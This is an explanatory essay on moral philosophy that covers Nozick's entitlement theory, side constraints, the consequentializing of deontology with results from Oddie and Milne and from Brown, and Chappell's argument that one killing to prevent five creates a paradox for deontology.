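Nozick compares just transfers to rules of inference in logic. If we start from true premises and use only valid rules, we get a true conclusion, and if we start from a just distribution and use only just transfers, we get a just distribution. But he points out that a conclusion we could validly derive from true premises is true even if we guessed it, whereas a distribution isn't just merely because it could have arisen by just steps. A thief's victims could have given him their property as presents, but they didn't, so he isn't entitled to it.

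Nozick's theory makes justice depend on what people actually did. This is an objection to the lenient reading, on which a change is acceptable merely because a gift could have produced it.

Sometimes even knowing that a transfer is a gift doesn't tell us whether it is just, because we also need to know how the giver got the thing. The Fraser Institute (2023), a Canadian think tank, illustrates his theory with a stolen car. Smith steals the car from Brown and gives it to Jones. Jones isn't entitled to it, because Smith had no right to give it away.

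Whether someone may take a thing back also depends on how the holder got it. If Yvain stole the gold from Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky may have a right to recover it, but if Yudkowsky gave it to him, taking it back is theft. Nozick admits that correcting past injustice, which he calls rectification, is difficult. He asks what the thief's descendants owe the victim's descendants and how far back we must go, and he knows of no thorough treatment of these questions. This is a real problem for his view, because almost any piece of land may have been stolen at some point, and its present owner may be unable to find out whether she has the right to sell it. Someone who judges distributions by their present features doesn't need to know the land's history.

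Nozick calls principles that judge a distribution only by its present structure *current time-slice principles*. To apply one, we need to know only how much each person has. If I have ten and you have five, the distribution would be just as fair if we swapped shares. Nozick thinks most people reject this as the whole truth about justice. When somebody is in prison for murder, we want to know what he did before we decide whether it is unjust that he has so little. A socialist who believes that workers are entitled to what they produce would still object to a society in which owners receive the workers' share and workers receive the owners', even though the amounts match those in the society he wants.

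A time-slice principle ignores who has which share, so it has to rank Yudkowsky's having the gold equally with Yvain's having it. The endpoint assumption doesn't require this, and a morality could meet it while ranking Yudkowsky's having the gold higher. But the gold case is a counterexample to both, since Nozick holds that moving from one distribution to another with the same structure can be an injustice.

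Recording earlier distributions doesn't solve the problem either. A principle might, for example, give people more now if they had less in the past. Nozick groups such principles with time-slice principles and calls them all *end-state* (or end-result) *principles*. A record of who had what on each day would show that Yudkowsky had the gold on Monday and Yvain had it on Tuesday, but not whether Yvain had stolen it.

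Nozick's best-known argument concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He starts with whatever distribution you think is just, and calls it D1. Chamberlain's contract gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to his home games. Over a season a million people happily pay to watch him, which leaves him with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2. He argues that if people were entitled to their money in D1, they were also entitled to spend it on watching Chamberlain, so D2 is also just.

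Suppose someone believes in equal shares and therefore ranks D1 above D2. Each 25-cent payment seems acceptable, but together the payments lead to D2. She must either forbid some of them or keep taking the money back. Nozick concludes that nobody can maintain an end-state principle without continually interfering in people's lives. He thinks this is also true of any *patterned* principle, which requires shares to vary with something such as merit or need. Free exchange will disturb even a pattern that takes history into account, such as one based on merit when merit depends on what people have done.

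The Chamberlain example is less conclusive than it looks. According to Bader and Meadowcroft's *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick's Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Peter Vallentyne thinks it presupposes absolute property rights and has no force against weak patterns, or against theories that require a pattern at the start and then let people trade. If the fans' rights to their money never included a right to pass it on untaxed, taxing Chamberlain takes nothing that was fully his. These criticisms are about which steps are just, and someone could accept them all and still think that history matters. A utilitarian would reject the starting point. She can let people buy tickets because that usually makes them happier, and tax the proceeds whenever that would make people happier still.

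Nozick's theory also covers only part of what we mean by "acceptable". Vallentyne points out in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* that Nozick uses "justice" only for duties we owe to individuals. A rich man who burns his spare food in front of his hungry neighbours may violate none of their rights in Nozick's sense and still act wrongly. So on this theory an unjust transfer is unacceptable, but a just one might be unacceptable for some other reason.

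### Whether constraints are irrational

We could try to respect rights by counting violations against an outcome. We would score each theft −1, add up the thefts each choice leads to, and choose the highest total. Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejects it. It would require us to steal once to prevent two other thefts, since −1 is better than −2. Numbers that fail the loop test therefore aren't enough for a constraint, because a person could still try to maximize their total.

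Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints. Course notes from Pomona College apply this to a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing another. He may not kill that person. He may save the others if he can do so without violating a constraint, but the theory doesn't require him to. His duties therefore don't conflict, though they would if he also had to minimize the number of innocent deaths.

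Many philosophers have found this puzzling. If violations are so terrible, why shouldn't we prevent as many as possible? Otsuka (2011), in *Are deontological constraints irrational?*, approaches the question through St Paul's doctrine that it is wrong to do evil so that good will come of it. In one of his examples, somebody sends a worker to certain death to repair the broadcast of a World Cup match for a billion viewers. A utilitarian can condemn this too, if she denies that small pleasures, however many, can add up to more than a life. But she can't give that answer when the harms are of the same kind. In another of his cases, as Bader and Meadowcroft describe it, a boulder is falling towards five people, and you could save them by pushing a sixth person into its path.

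Otsuka considers whether we can make constraints rational by restating them as goals, perhaps by giving each person the goal of minimizing the violations that she herself commits. Bader and Meadowcroft report that this proposal has straightforward counterexamples. Thomson's surgeon seems to be one. If he killed a sixth patient to save the five he has poisoned, he would reduce the number of people he murders from five to one, but killing the sixth would still be wrong.

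We can avoid this by giving the surgeon a goal about the present, to commit no murder *now*. That gives the right verdict, but Otsuka finds the distinction arbitrary. If the surgeon's goal is to have committed fewer murders, it is hard to see why the one he would commit this afternoon should matter more than the five he committed this morning.

Otsuka thinks it more promising to base constraints on people's moral status. Nozick argues that we may not use one person as a tool for others because each of us is a separate individual with only one life. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) explains that constraints correspond to rights, so if Jones may not use Smith without his consent, Smith has a right that Jones not do so. But separateness can't be enough. Otsuka remarks, in a passage Zwolinski cites in his review of the *Companion*, that deer also lead separate lives,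 and Nozick doesn't give them side constraints. Nozick suggests that what matters is our ability to lead a meaningful life. If we had to *promote* meaningful lives, though, we would push the sixth person to save the other five. Otsuka concludes that we must *respect* this ability instead.

He then raises a difficulty for this view too. The more inviolable people are, the fewer things anyone may do to save them. Under a constraint against pushing, each of the six people is safe from being pushed, but the five in the boulder's path are harder to save. It isn't obvious that being inviolable gives a person a higher status than being worth saving even by pushing someone else. Before anyone knows who will stand where, each of the six has a five in six chance of dying if nobody pushes, and a one in six chance if somebody does. A defender of constraints has to explain why inviolability is worth having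 at those odds, much as she has to explain why she would leave the suitcase on the bridge.

Mack (2005), in *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights*, gives another defence of constraints, which he thinks Nozick needed but didn't properly supply. It starts from the idea that you need not sacrifice yourself for the best overall outcome. Mack argues that if you have this freedom, other people may not suppress your exercise of it, even for the overall good. In the boulder case, the sixth person need not jump, so you may not push him. The step from your freedom to other people's duty needs its own argument, because I may be free to keep running in a race without your having to let me win.

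Richard Arneson accepts constraints but not absolute ones. As Bader and Meadowcroft describe his proposal, a theory could include both constraints and goals about the state of the world, along with principles for weighing them against each other. On his view, the first and last states matter, but they don't settle whether a change is acceptable.

In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling defend an older position, which they associate with the British philosopher W. D. Ross, that what is right is independent of what is good. They also challenge philosophers such as Kamm who defend deontology by appealing to value. Someone who agrees with McNaughton and Rawling can reject the charge of irrationality at its first step, because she never claimed that the point of not pushing people is to have fewer people pushed, but she can't offer the five people under the boulder much of an explanation.

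## Including past acts in the description of a state

A defender of the endpoint assumption can agree that a gift differs from a theft and still keep the assumption by including more in each state. So far, "Yvain has the gold" has been one state however he got it. A *history-inclusive state* also includes who did what to bring it about. Yvain having the gold as a present is then a different state from Yvain having it as loot, so the gift and the theft can have different verdicts.

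### What the repair does to the gold example

If descriptions of states include past thefts, Sawin's example has three states. In Untouched, Yudkowsky has the gold and nobody has ever taken it. In Stolen, Yvain has it after one theft, and in Returned, Yudkowsky has it again after two. Going from Untouched to Stolen is wrong, and so is going from Stolen to Returned. By the two-wrongs rule, going from Untouched to Returned is also wrong. When Untouched and Returned were the same state, this implied that it was wrong for Yudkowsky to keep his own gold. Now that they are different states, it implies only that committing both thefts is wrong, which the deontologist already believed. Her verdicts fit an ordering with Untouched at the top and Returned at the bottom.

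Completeness is no longer a problem for the defender either. Nobody can change Stolen back into Untouched, because no act can make it true that the theft never happened. Ranking the two states requires a verdict on that impossible change, and the defender can choose a verdict that keeps the three conditions true.

If the description of a state includes a complete record of past acts, any morality that judges acts one at a time can be expressed as an ordering of states. Each state can then come about in only one way, so no series of acts leads back to its start. We give today's state the value 0, subract 1 for each wrong act, and leave the value unchanged for each acceptable one. An act is then acceptable exactly when it doesn't lower the value. We can do this for Nozick's theory, the Ten Commandments or a rule against stepping on cracks in the pavement, because the values only count the wrong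 acts so far. A deontologist can therefore accept Sawin's conditions without changing her moral beliefs.

Sawin's point about simplicity also fails if states include complete histories, because it relied on many changes sharing a few states. Each act then leads to its own state, so we have as many new states to rank as we had acts to judge.

Recording past acts doesn't resolve the case of Mary's two dials, because Huemer's argument never depended on returning to the first state. If each turn is wrong and the pair is right, an ordering would have to rank the state after one turn below the original, and the state after both turns lower still, yet also at least as high as the original. Recording Mary's plan might remove this conflict, if each turn is permissible as part of a plan that helps both men. Recording the turns does weaken Huemer's comparison with a single dial that has the same effect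 on both men's pain, since turning that dial and turning Mary's two dials now lead to different states. But his main argument relies on the rule for acts, not on a ranking of states.

### Whether an act can be part of its own outcome

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, distinguishes an act's *narrow outcome*, its later effects, from its *broad outcome*, which also includes the act itself. If you push the large man off the footbridge, the narrow outcome is one death instead of five, and the broad outcome also includes a killing. Counting an act as part of what it brings about may seem like cheating because we normally have the narrow outcome in mind.

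In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann describes two ways of defending the broad sense. In 1966 Oldenquist proposed that a lie is a consequence of speaking in a certain way, which is in turn a consequence of intentions and bodily movements. Atwell objected that cheating in an exam may involve writing answers on cards and then looking at them, but isn't identical to any of these events or to the whole sequence. James Dreier defends the broad sense without dividing acts up in this way. He says that my having told a lie is a consequence of my lying, though not a causal one. Broome similarly holds that one consequence of breaking a promise is that somebody has broken it. Whatever is bad about breaking the promise is then also bad about the outcome.

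Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, goes further and defines an act as a pair of states, the one before it and the one it brings about. This makes the endpoint assumption true by definition. Oswald's killing of Kennedy, for example, is the pair made up of a state in which Kennedy is sitting in his limousine and a slightly later state in which he is dead. For this to work, the later state must include more than Kennedy's death, because he could also have died of a stroke. Peterson allows states to include such facts. If you promise a dying friend to remember her and then don't, the later state contains a broken promise, even if nobody is less happy.

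### Stealing once to prevent five thefts

Recording thefts in the description of a state is not enough to give us a constraint against stealing. Suppose Tom will steal five bicycles tonight unless you steal a neighbour's van that he plans to borrow. If every theft counts −1, stealing the van gives −1 and leaving it gives −5, so you should steal it. Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it.

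We can't solve the problem by counting your thefts as worse than Tom's in a ranking that everyone shares. If each of your thefts counts −10 and each of Tom's −1, you may not steal once to stop five thefts by Tom, but Tom should steal once to stop a single theft by you. Baumann uses promises to explain the same difficulty. A constraint requires each of two people to keep her own promise, but no single ranking can make each promise more valuable than the other.

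The usual solution is an *agent-relative ranking*, which can differ from one person to another. In your ranking, your own thefts count −10 and everybody else's −1. In Tom's, his thefts count −10 and yours −1. Your ranking now gives −5 for leaving the van where it is and −10 for stealing it, so you should leave it. Your ranking puts the outcome without your theft higher even if your honesty is bad *for* you, leaving you poorer and unhappier.

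With these numbers the constraint isn't absolute, because you should steal the van to prevent eleven thefts. To make it absolute, we can rank outcomes first by how many thefts you commit and use other people's thefts only to break ties. This is the dictionary-like ordering from the example of the patient and the flowers.

But the ranking gives the wrong answer when the thefts you can prevent are your own. Suppose you owe money to a violent lender. You can pay him off today by stealing from a shop till. You know that if you don't, the interest will grow and you will give in and steal five times next month. Stealing today gives −10 and not stealing gives −50, so by this ranking you should steal. The goal of minimizing your own violations failed in the same way for Thomson's surgeon.

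We can forbid the theft from the till by making the ranking relative to the time as well. The ranking then assigns −10 to a theft you commit now and −1 to every other theft, including your own later ones.

| How we count thefts | Stealing once to prevent five thefts by Tom | Stealing once to prevent five later thefts of your own |
|---|---|---|
| Every theft −1 | −1 against −5: steal | −1 against −5: steal |
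| Your own −10, others' −1 | −10 against −5: don't steal | −10 against −50: steal |
| Your own theft now −10, every other theft −1 | −10 against −5: don't steal | −10 against −5: don't steal |

This gives the deontologist's verdicts, but it requires a new ranking for every moment. A member called Carl makes this objection in a LessWrong thread, *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*. He says a ban on lying needs a function that puts infinite weight on lying at the present moment, and then a different function a moment later. If we put infinite weight on later lies in advance, the function could permit a lie now to prevent them.

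Another member replied that one lasting function would be enough if it assigned minus infinity to any history in which he lies. Under this function he can never gain by lying now to avoid lying later, because one lie is already as bad as a hundred. But the function gives no guidance to anyone who has already lied, which includes most of us, because every history still open to them has the same value.

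Nair, in *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, points out that a shared ranking can accommodate more constraints than people assume if it takes account of why someone steals or kills. Suppose a theft committed to prevent other thefts counts as −10, and any other theft as −1, whoever commits it and whenever. Leaving the van then gives −5 and stealing it gives −10, and the same is true of the till. Nair suggests a possible reason for such a ranking. Someone who would have committed murder if nobody had stopped her has dirty hands even though she killed nobody, and an outcome may be better if people refrain with clean hands. He doesn't claim this is a plausible view of value, but it means we can't rule out a shared ranking just by counting murders or thefts.

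### What Oddie and Milne prove

*Consequentializing* a moral theory means finding a ranking of outcomes on which the acts it permits are exactly those with a top-ranked outcome. Dreier's method is to include in the outcome whatever features of an act are relevant according to the theory. Douglas Portmore's *Deontic Equivalence Thesis*, as Baumann quotes it, is that any remotely plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts.

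Oddie and Milne's *Act and value* (1991) proves a result of this kind. According to Nair, they assume that there are finitely many agents and times, though perhaps infinitely many possible worlds. Each agent at each time has finitely many acts to choose from, and each act has finitely many possible outcomes with definite probabilities. They also assume that "better than" has a few structural properties, such as transitivity. Peterson adds that they assume a moral theory sorts acts into finitely many categories, such as right and wrong.

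An act's *expected value* is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Oddie and Milne show that, whatever verdicts a theory gives, we can assign values to outcomes so that an act is in the top category exactly when no alternative has a higher expected value.

Peterson accepts the conclusion but thinks that many non-consequentialists would reject the assumptions. If every outcome has an ordinary number as its value, any two outcomes are comparable. But someone who must violate either her brother's rights or her sister's may think that neither outcome is better and that they aren't equally good. Ordinary numbers also make every difference in value finite. So if one good act is slightly better than another, a lottery between the better act and a murder will be better than a guarantee of the other good act, provided the chance of murder is small enough. Peterson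 thinks that Kant and Nozick would refuse such a trade.

Peterson offers his own theorem, based on the fact that we are never quite sure which act is best. Suppose you are 99% sure that you promised to return a library book today, and so 99% sure that you ought to return it. Peterson uses an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed it for choices such as picking a wine from a list. The probability of choosing a particular red wine should equal the probability of choosing some red, multiplied by the probability of choosing that wine from among the reds. Peterson applies this axiom to the probability that an act has the highest moral status. It follows that we can give acts numbers in proportion to these probabilities, so that if keeping the book gets 1, returning it gets 99.

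These numbers seem to measure confidence rather than how good an outcome is. If you find a note that makes you 99.9% sure of your promise, returning the book becomes worth 999 times as much as keeping it, even though nothing about the promise or the librarian has changed. Peterson's theorem avoids the assumptions he dislikes in Oddie and Milne, but the result is further from what a consequentialist usually means by value.

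### Theories that no single ranking fits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories can't be consequentialized. His outcomes are whole possible worlds, so they already include everything that anyone has done. A theory is consequentialist, in his sense, if there is exactly one complete ordering of worlds whose top-ranked options are always the permissible ones. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

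- *Agent neutrality*: if two people face the same options, the same ones are permissible for both.
- *No moral dilemmas*: in every choice, at least one option is permissible.
- *Dominance*: if x is permissible and y is wrong in some choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

Brown constructs the ordering by ranking y at least as high as x when y is permissible in a choice between just those two. The ordering is complete because at least one of any two options is permissible. For transitivity, suppose that y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z doesn't rank at least as high as x. Then z is wrong in a choice between x and z, so by dominance it is wrong when all three are available. If y were permissible among the three, z would also be wrong in a choice between just y and z, which it isn't. So y is wrong among the three. Then x must be wrong too, because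 otherwise y would be wrong in a choice between just x and y. All three options are therefore wrong, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas.

This achieves much of what Sawin wanted, because it derives a ranking from permissions and shows exactly which permissions allow such a ranking. But Brown asks which of several worlds a person may choose, not whether she may change one state into another. He therefore doesn't have to say whether impossible changes, such as undoing a theft, are permissible.

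Many constraints violate agent neutrality. Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, gives a short version of Brown's argument. If Mary doesn't commit a murder, John will, and if John doesn't, Mary will. There are only two possible outcomes, one in which only Mary murders and one in which only John does. If the first is better, Mary ought to murder. If the second is better, John ought to. If they are equally good, each may murder. No shared ranking makes both murders wrong, however much history we include in the outcomes. Nair's earlier ranking by clean and dirty hands can't help, because there are no other outcomes for it to rank highest.

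An absolute ban on violating rights may breach the condition against dilemmas, if there are situations in which every option violates somebody's rights. Peterson thinks that a consequentialist can allow for dilemmas by leaving some outcomes unranked. Brown replies that if nothing is better than an option, it is among the best, even if something else can't be compared with it. If he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral, you can't complain merely because Stonehenge is neither more impressive, nor less, nor equally so. If Brown is right, a consequentialist can't say that choosing either of two unranked options is wrong.

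Dominance rules out theories that only require you to do fairly well. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being in the best one. If the options have 120, 100 and 80 units, you may choose 120 or 100, but not 80. If the 120 option is replaced by one with 60 units, 80 becomes permissible. No fixed ranking of 100 and 80 can explain this, since both are available in each choice. The verdicts in Muñoz's collapsing building case violate dominance in the same way. If you can save one person or nobody, you may do either. If you could also save two with the same sacrifice, saving only one becomes wrong, though saving nobody is still permissible.

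A consequentializer will want to bring back agent-relative rankings at this point. Brown considers a version that ranks pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds alone. He compares it to a race, where you and I both aim to win but would achieve this in different ways. He objects that if one such ranking fits the verdicts, many do. Suppose your ranking puts your honesty above your theft, and Tom's puts his honesty above his theft. Neither your choices nor Tom's settle whether your honesty, from your point of view, ranks above Tom's honesty from his. We can answer either way and get the same verdicts, so there isn't exactly one ranking to maximize.

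This objection depends heavily on the words "exactly one". A consequentializer can reply that she never wanted to compare your point of view with Tom's, and that a separate ranking for each person is enough. Brown accepts that such a view is coherent, but says it gives each of us a different thing to maximize. Someone who began with Sawin's claim that the states fall into *a* preference order gives up a good deal by accepting separate rankings. According to an abstract, *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* proposes to avoid this by assessing states in a first-personal way while keeping consequentialism agent-neutral.

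Oddie and Milne's theorem seems to contradict Brown's. The apparent conflict depends largely on whether different people can face the same outcomes. If no outcome appeared in two choices, we could rank every permissible outcome above every impermissible one without contradiction. Brown's argument requires that Mary and John can both choose between the same two worlds. He assumes for simplicity that anyone could face any set of worlds, and he admits that agent neutrality might have no force if we considered only choices that people could really have. According to Nair, Oddie and Milne could escape cases like Brown's only by denying that Mary and John can genuinely act in them, which he finds implausible. The more we include in an outcome, the less often two people will share one, so including fuller histories makes consequentializing easier and its success less informative.

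### When the ranking can't be a ranking of goodness

Nair distinguishes cases by how deeply they conflict with consequentialism. Consequentialism implies that it is always permissible to do what has the best outcome, which philosophers call the "compelling idea". The case of Mary and John doesn't refute that idea. If the two outcomes are equally good, neither is best, and the only conflict is that consequentialism permits murders that a deontologist forbids. The logic of "better than" never rules out a tie, so no argument from that logic alone can refute the compelling idea.

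To go further, Nair adds a principle he calls *Unanimity*: if everyone ought to prefer one outcome to another, it is better. He then describes two people, A and B, who have each hired three assassins to kill three innocent people. Each can press a button, and an automatic email calls off some of the assassins:

| | B doesn't press | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't press** | One murder each | A: 3 murders, B: 0 |
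| **A presses** | A: 0 murders, B: 3 | Two murders each |

Whatever B does, if A presses, A commits one fewer murder and B commits two more. If there is a constraint against murder, A should press, because not pressing would mean murdering one person to prevent B from murdering two. The same holds for B. A shared ranking can require both to press only if it ranks the outcome where both press as the best of the four and the outcome where neither presses as the worst, even though four people die in the first and only two in the second.

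When the agent-relative ranking from the van example is applied to murders, each person counts her own murders as −10 and the other's as −1. The outcome is then worth −11 to each of them if neither presses and −22 if both press. Both people rank neither pressing above both pressing, yet each has reason to press. By Unanimity, neither pressing is better, so the shared ranking that fits the constraint can't be a ranking by goodness.

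Nair's case is artificial, since it treats failing to call off an assassin as a new murder. Thomson's surgeon, who may not kill a sixth patient to save the five he has poisoned, suggests that a deontologist might treat the two differently. But Nair's point about Oddie and Milne doesn't depend on the assassins. Oddie and Milne assume so little about "better than" that "worse than" also meets their assumptions. Their theorem would therefore also provide a ranking for someone who thinks that we should always do what has the *worst* outcome, so it shows that some ordering fits a moral view, not that the outcomes ranked higher are better.

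### Whether consequentializing is a gimmick

Dreier wants to consequentialize common-sense morality to free it from what he calls a stigma. People who deny consequentialism seem to say that we must sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical. But if breaking a promise makes the outcome worse from the agent's point of view, she doesn't do less good from that point of view by keeping it. Portmore has a more positive reason. Our actions are how we affect the world, so he finds it natural to think that our reasons for acting depend on our reasons for preferring some outcomes to others.

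Muñoz thinks that consequentializing removes this reason for being a consequentialist. If acting is only a way of producing outcomes, it is hard to see how an act with the best outcome could be wrong. But someone who says that pushing the man off the footbridge is bad in itself, even though it leads to fewer deaths, has admitted that there is more to an act than what it produces, so she has no special reason to insist that only outcomes matter. Portmore can answer that an act "produces" itself, in the broad sense. This preserves the wording of his argument but loses much of its appeal, which came from thinking of an act as a means to something else.

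Peterson defends consequentialism with an *asymmetry argument*. If consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues, while theories based on these can't account for the fundamental importance of consequences, consequentialism seems preferable. He thinks this is valuable for the tools it would give other theories, and he doesn't claim that it tells us what to do. For example, someone who believes in duties could distinguish between fulfilling as many as possible in fact and fulfilling as many as possible in expectation.

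The asymmetry is doubtful, because deontological theories can also be made to reproduce consequentialist verdicts. Baumann calls this "deontologizing". Sachs proposes writing down every verdict of a consequentialist theory as a commandment, such as "Don't kill Jones". Kagan compares such a list to a shopping list. Portmore himself points out that a Kantian could reproduce utilitarianism by saying that we treat people as ends in themselves exactly when we give everyone's interests equal weight in maximizing the total. Peterson replies in a footnote that standard theories of duty forbid murdering a friend whatever the consequences, while most consequentialists would not. But many deontologists reject absolute prohibitions, and he compares standard theories of duty with a consequentialism that may use any values.

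Peter Vallentyne made a blunter complaint in the title of his 1988 article, "Gimmicky Representation of Moral Theories". According to Baumann, Dreier nevertheless credits Vallentyne as one of the people who had the idea before Dreier did. Values that merely count wrong acts are an obvious gimmick, because we have to know which acts are wrong before we can assign them. Counting your own thefts as −10 and others' as −1 is less of a gimmick, because it has implications we didn't put in one at a time. For instance, it implies that you should steal to prevent eleven thefts by others, which a deontologist may think is false. The closer a ranking comes to fitting every possible theory, the less we can learn from it about any of them. It is a further question whether even an informative ranking explains why acts are right.

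Brown thinks it is good for consequentialism that it can't accommodate every moral view, because a theory that could would have no content. He also gives non-consequentialists another way to avoid Dreier's stigma. If "the good" means the one thing that everyone ought to maximize, they can deny that there is such a thing, as chemists came to deny that phlogiston exists. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontologists and consequentialists need not disagree about verdicts. If so, a deontologist doesn't become a consequentialist just because a consequentialist theory gives the same verdicts.

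### Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart

Describing outcomes in more detail can answer almost any charge of inconsistency, not only the one against the two-wrongs rule. Broome gives the example of Maurice in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to refuse the mountains, so his preferences seem to form a circle. Maurice can answer that staying at home after refusing Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing the mountains. If we always accept such answers, nobody can violate transitivity.

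Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason to think less of a holiday at home, then that holiday counts as two different outcomes and Maurice's preferences are not circular; otherwise it counts as one, and his preferences are circular and irrational. Under this rule, rationality must sometimes require a person to be indifferent between two alternatives, whatever that person cares about.

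With this rule, Sawin's conditions can again exclude some moralities. Suppose a man has a taboo against carrying gold over a certain bridge in either direction. Two crossings return the gold to where it started, so his morality violates the two-wrongs rule, as the ban on theft did. He could try to avoid this by including the number of crossings in the description of the state. But if nobody has a reason to care whether the gold has crossed the bridge twice or never, Broome's rule doesn't allow that, and the conditions count against his taboo.

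The deontologist is in a better position. She may distinguish Untouched from Returned, because it is rational to prefer that nobody has robbed Yudkowsky and Yvain, even if the gold has ended up in the same place. The conditions then exclude the taboo and allow the ban on theft. But they don't establish that robbery matters and crossing a bridge doesn't. We had to decide that before we could say which states there were, and someone who takes the taboo seriously will decide it differently.

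Suppose, in a less obvious case, that Mary could bring Anton's and Bruno's pain down to 2 by turning either one dial or two. If the men have no reason to prefer one method, the outcomes are the same by Broome's rule, and the endpoint assumption requires the same verdict on both methods. If it matters to Anton that Mary never hurts him for Bruno's sake, even for a second, the outcomes differ, and the verdicts may differ too. Here too, we have to know whether that brief harm matters before we can apply the rule, and this is much of what Huemer and the deontologist were arguing about.

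## Whether calling an act wrong commits us to a preference between outcomes

Sawin called his ordering of states a preference order, but he built it from permissions, so A's ranking above B does not imply that anyone should prefer A to B. A deontologist whose verdicts fit an ordering of states that include their histories may still ask whether she has to want the higher-ranked states, and whether other people have to.

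The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raises this question in an interview, *Discussing ethical altruism and consequentialism vs. deontology*, by asking whether we should want others to act rightly. He thinks the answer is obvious only if everyone shares the reasons that make acts right, such as reasons to promote the common good. Many deontologists believe that a constraint gives each person a special reason not to violate it herself, which a bystander need not share.

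Chappell's *Preference and Prevention* (Free & Equal, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of deontology. According to *robust deontology*, we should all generally prefer that people act permissibly rather than seriously wrongly, with exceptions such as when the wrong act would save your own child. According to *quiet deontology*, wrongness settles only what the agent may do, and bystanders should hope that she does whatever has the best outcome, even if it is wrong.

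Chappell argues that robust deontology is false, so anyone who wants to keep constraints has to accept quiet deontology. The abstract of an earlier talk, *Preference and Prevention* (NTU, 2022), left less room for this option because it assumed that a constraint matters only if we should generally want people to respect it.

### The four outcomes

Five people are each about to murder a different victim. A sixth potential killer, whom Chappell calls Protagonist, may be able to prevent these murders by killing somebody else. Chappell's post *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), an earlier version of the argument, describes four ways this could turn out:

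| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | The five victims |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills a sixth person to save the five, and succeeds | The sixth person |
| Failed Prevention | Kills a sixth person to save the five, and fails | All six |
| Six Killings | Kills a sixth person for fun | All six |

These outcomes include what people do and why, so a deontologist can't object that they leave out the difference between killing someone and letting others kill.

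The first two rows alone raise the older puzzle about constraints that Hurley (2013) describes in *Paradox of Deontology*, which is how anyone could prefer more violations to fewer. Chappell thinks the puzzle assumes what the deontologist denies. He grants, for the sake of argument, that one killing can be worse than five if the killer uses his victim as a means to prevent the five.

### The argument step by step

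Chappell asks what a neutral observer, who knows all the facts and has no personal stake, may or should prefer. He calls one outcome *vastly* preferable to another if the preference for it should be stronger than our preference that one ordinary murder not happen. In the 2025 version, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Protagonist acts wrongly in One Killing to Prevent Five, because he violates an important constraint. He ought to bring about Five Killings instead.
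2. If someone can bring about only one of two outcomes, and a constraint of this kind makes the first wrong and leaves the second permissible, then a neutral observer may prefer the second.
3. So she may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
4. She should vastly prefer One Killing to Prevent Five to Failed Prevention.
5. She should find Failed Prevention at least as preferable as Six Killings.
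6. So she may vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings.
7. But she may not, because these two outcomes differ by only one ordinary murder.

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other. A deontologist who keeps step 1 therefore has to reject step 2, 4 or 5, or the inference to step 6.

The main support for step 4 is that the sixth person dies in both outcomes. Once Protagonist has killed him, the outcomes differ only in whether five more murders happen, and nobody has any reason to want them to. One reader of the 2021 post objected that Protagonist acts equally wrongly whether or not he succeeds. Chappell can accept this, because step 4 is about which world we should prefer. We can likewise think two drunk drivers equally reckless and still be very glad that one of them missed a child.

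Numbers make the conflict easier to see, though Chappell doesn't assume that we can simply add up murders. Suppose each ordinary murder makes an outcome worse by 1, so that Five Killings is at −5 and Six Killings at −6. By step 5, Failed Prevention is at −6 or higher. By step 4, One Killing to Prevent Five is more than 1 above Failed Prevention, which puts it above −5. It is then better than Five Killings, so the observer can't have the preference for Five Killings that step 3 allows. To allow that preference, we would have to put One Killing to Prevent Five between −5 and −6, but then preventing five murders would matter less than preventing one.

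We can rank the outcomes from best to worst as Five Killings, One Killing to Prevent Five, Failed Prevention, and Six Killings. This ranking is complete and transitive, and the contradiction appears only when we ask how much better each outcome is than the next. Sawin's conditions concern only the order, so a morality could meet them all and still give a ranking that is hard to accept as a guide to how much we should care.

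For the same reason, the inference to step 6 requires not only transitivity but also that strengths of preference add up along the chain, so that we prefer the first outcome to the last at least as strongly as we prefer any outcome to the next. Someone who agrees with Temkin that what matters can depend on what we are comparing might deny this. She could say that the five murders matter enormously when the sixth person dies either way, but that this doesn't determine how far apart the outcomes are in other comparisons. She would then have to give up a single scale of how bad outcomes are.

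The claim in the 2021 version was that everyone *should* prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. The claim in the 2025 version is only that a neutral observer *may*, which makes the argument harder to escape. A deontologist can't avoid the contradiction by letting bystanders prefer either outcome, since an observer who preferred Five Killings would still face it. She also can't avoid it by ranking the two outcomes equally, since that would put One Killing to Prevent Five at −5, which is still too low for step 4.

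### Setiya's defence of the preference for five killings

Kieran Setiya had already defended a form of robust deontology in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018). He rejects the usual assumption that a constraint against killing requires an agent-relative ranking. He holds that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, "you should not want others to do so either" (quoted in Chappell's *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*, 2017). A stranger who hears about Protagonist should therefore hope that he leaves the sixth person alone, just as Protagonist himself should. Everyone can share this preference, whatever their part in the story.

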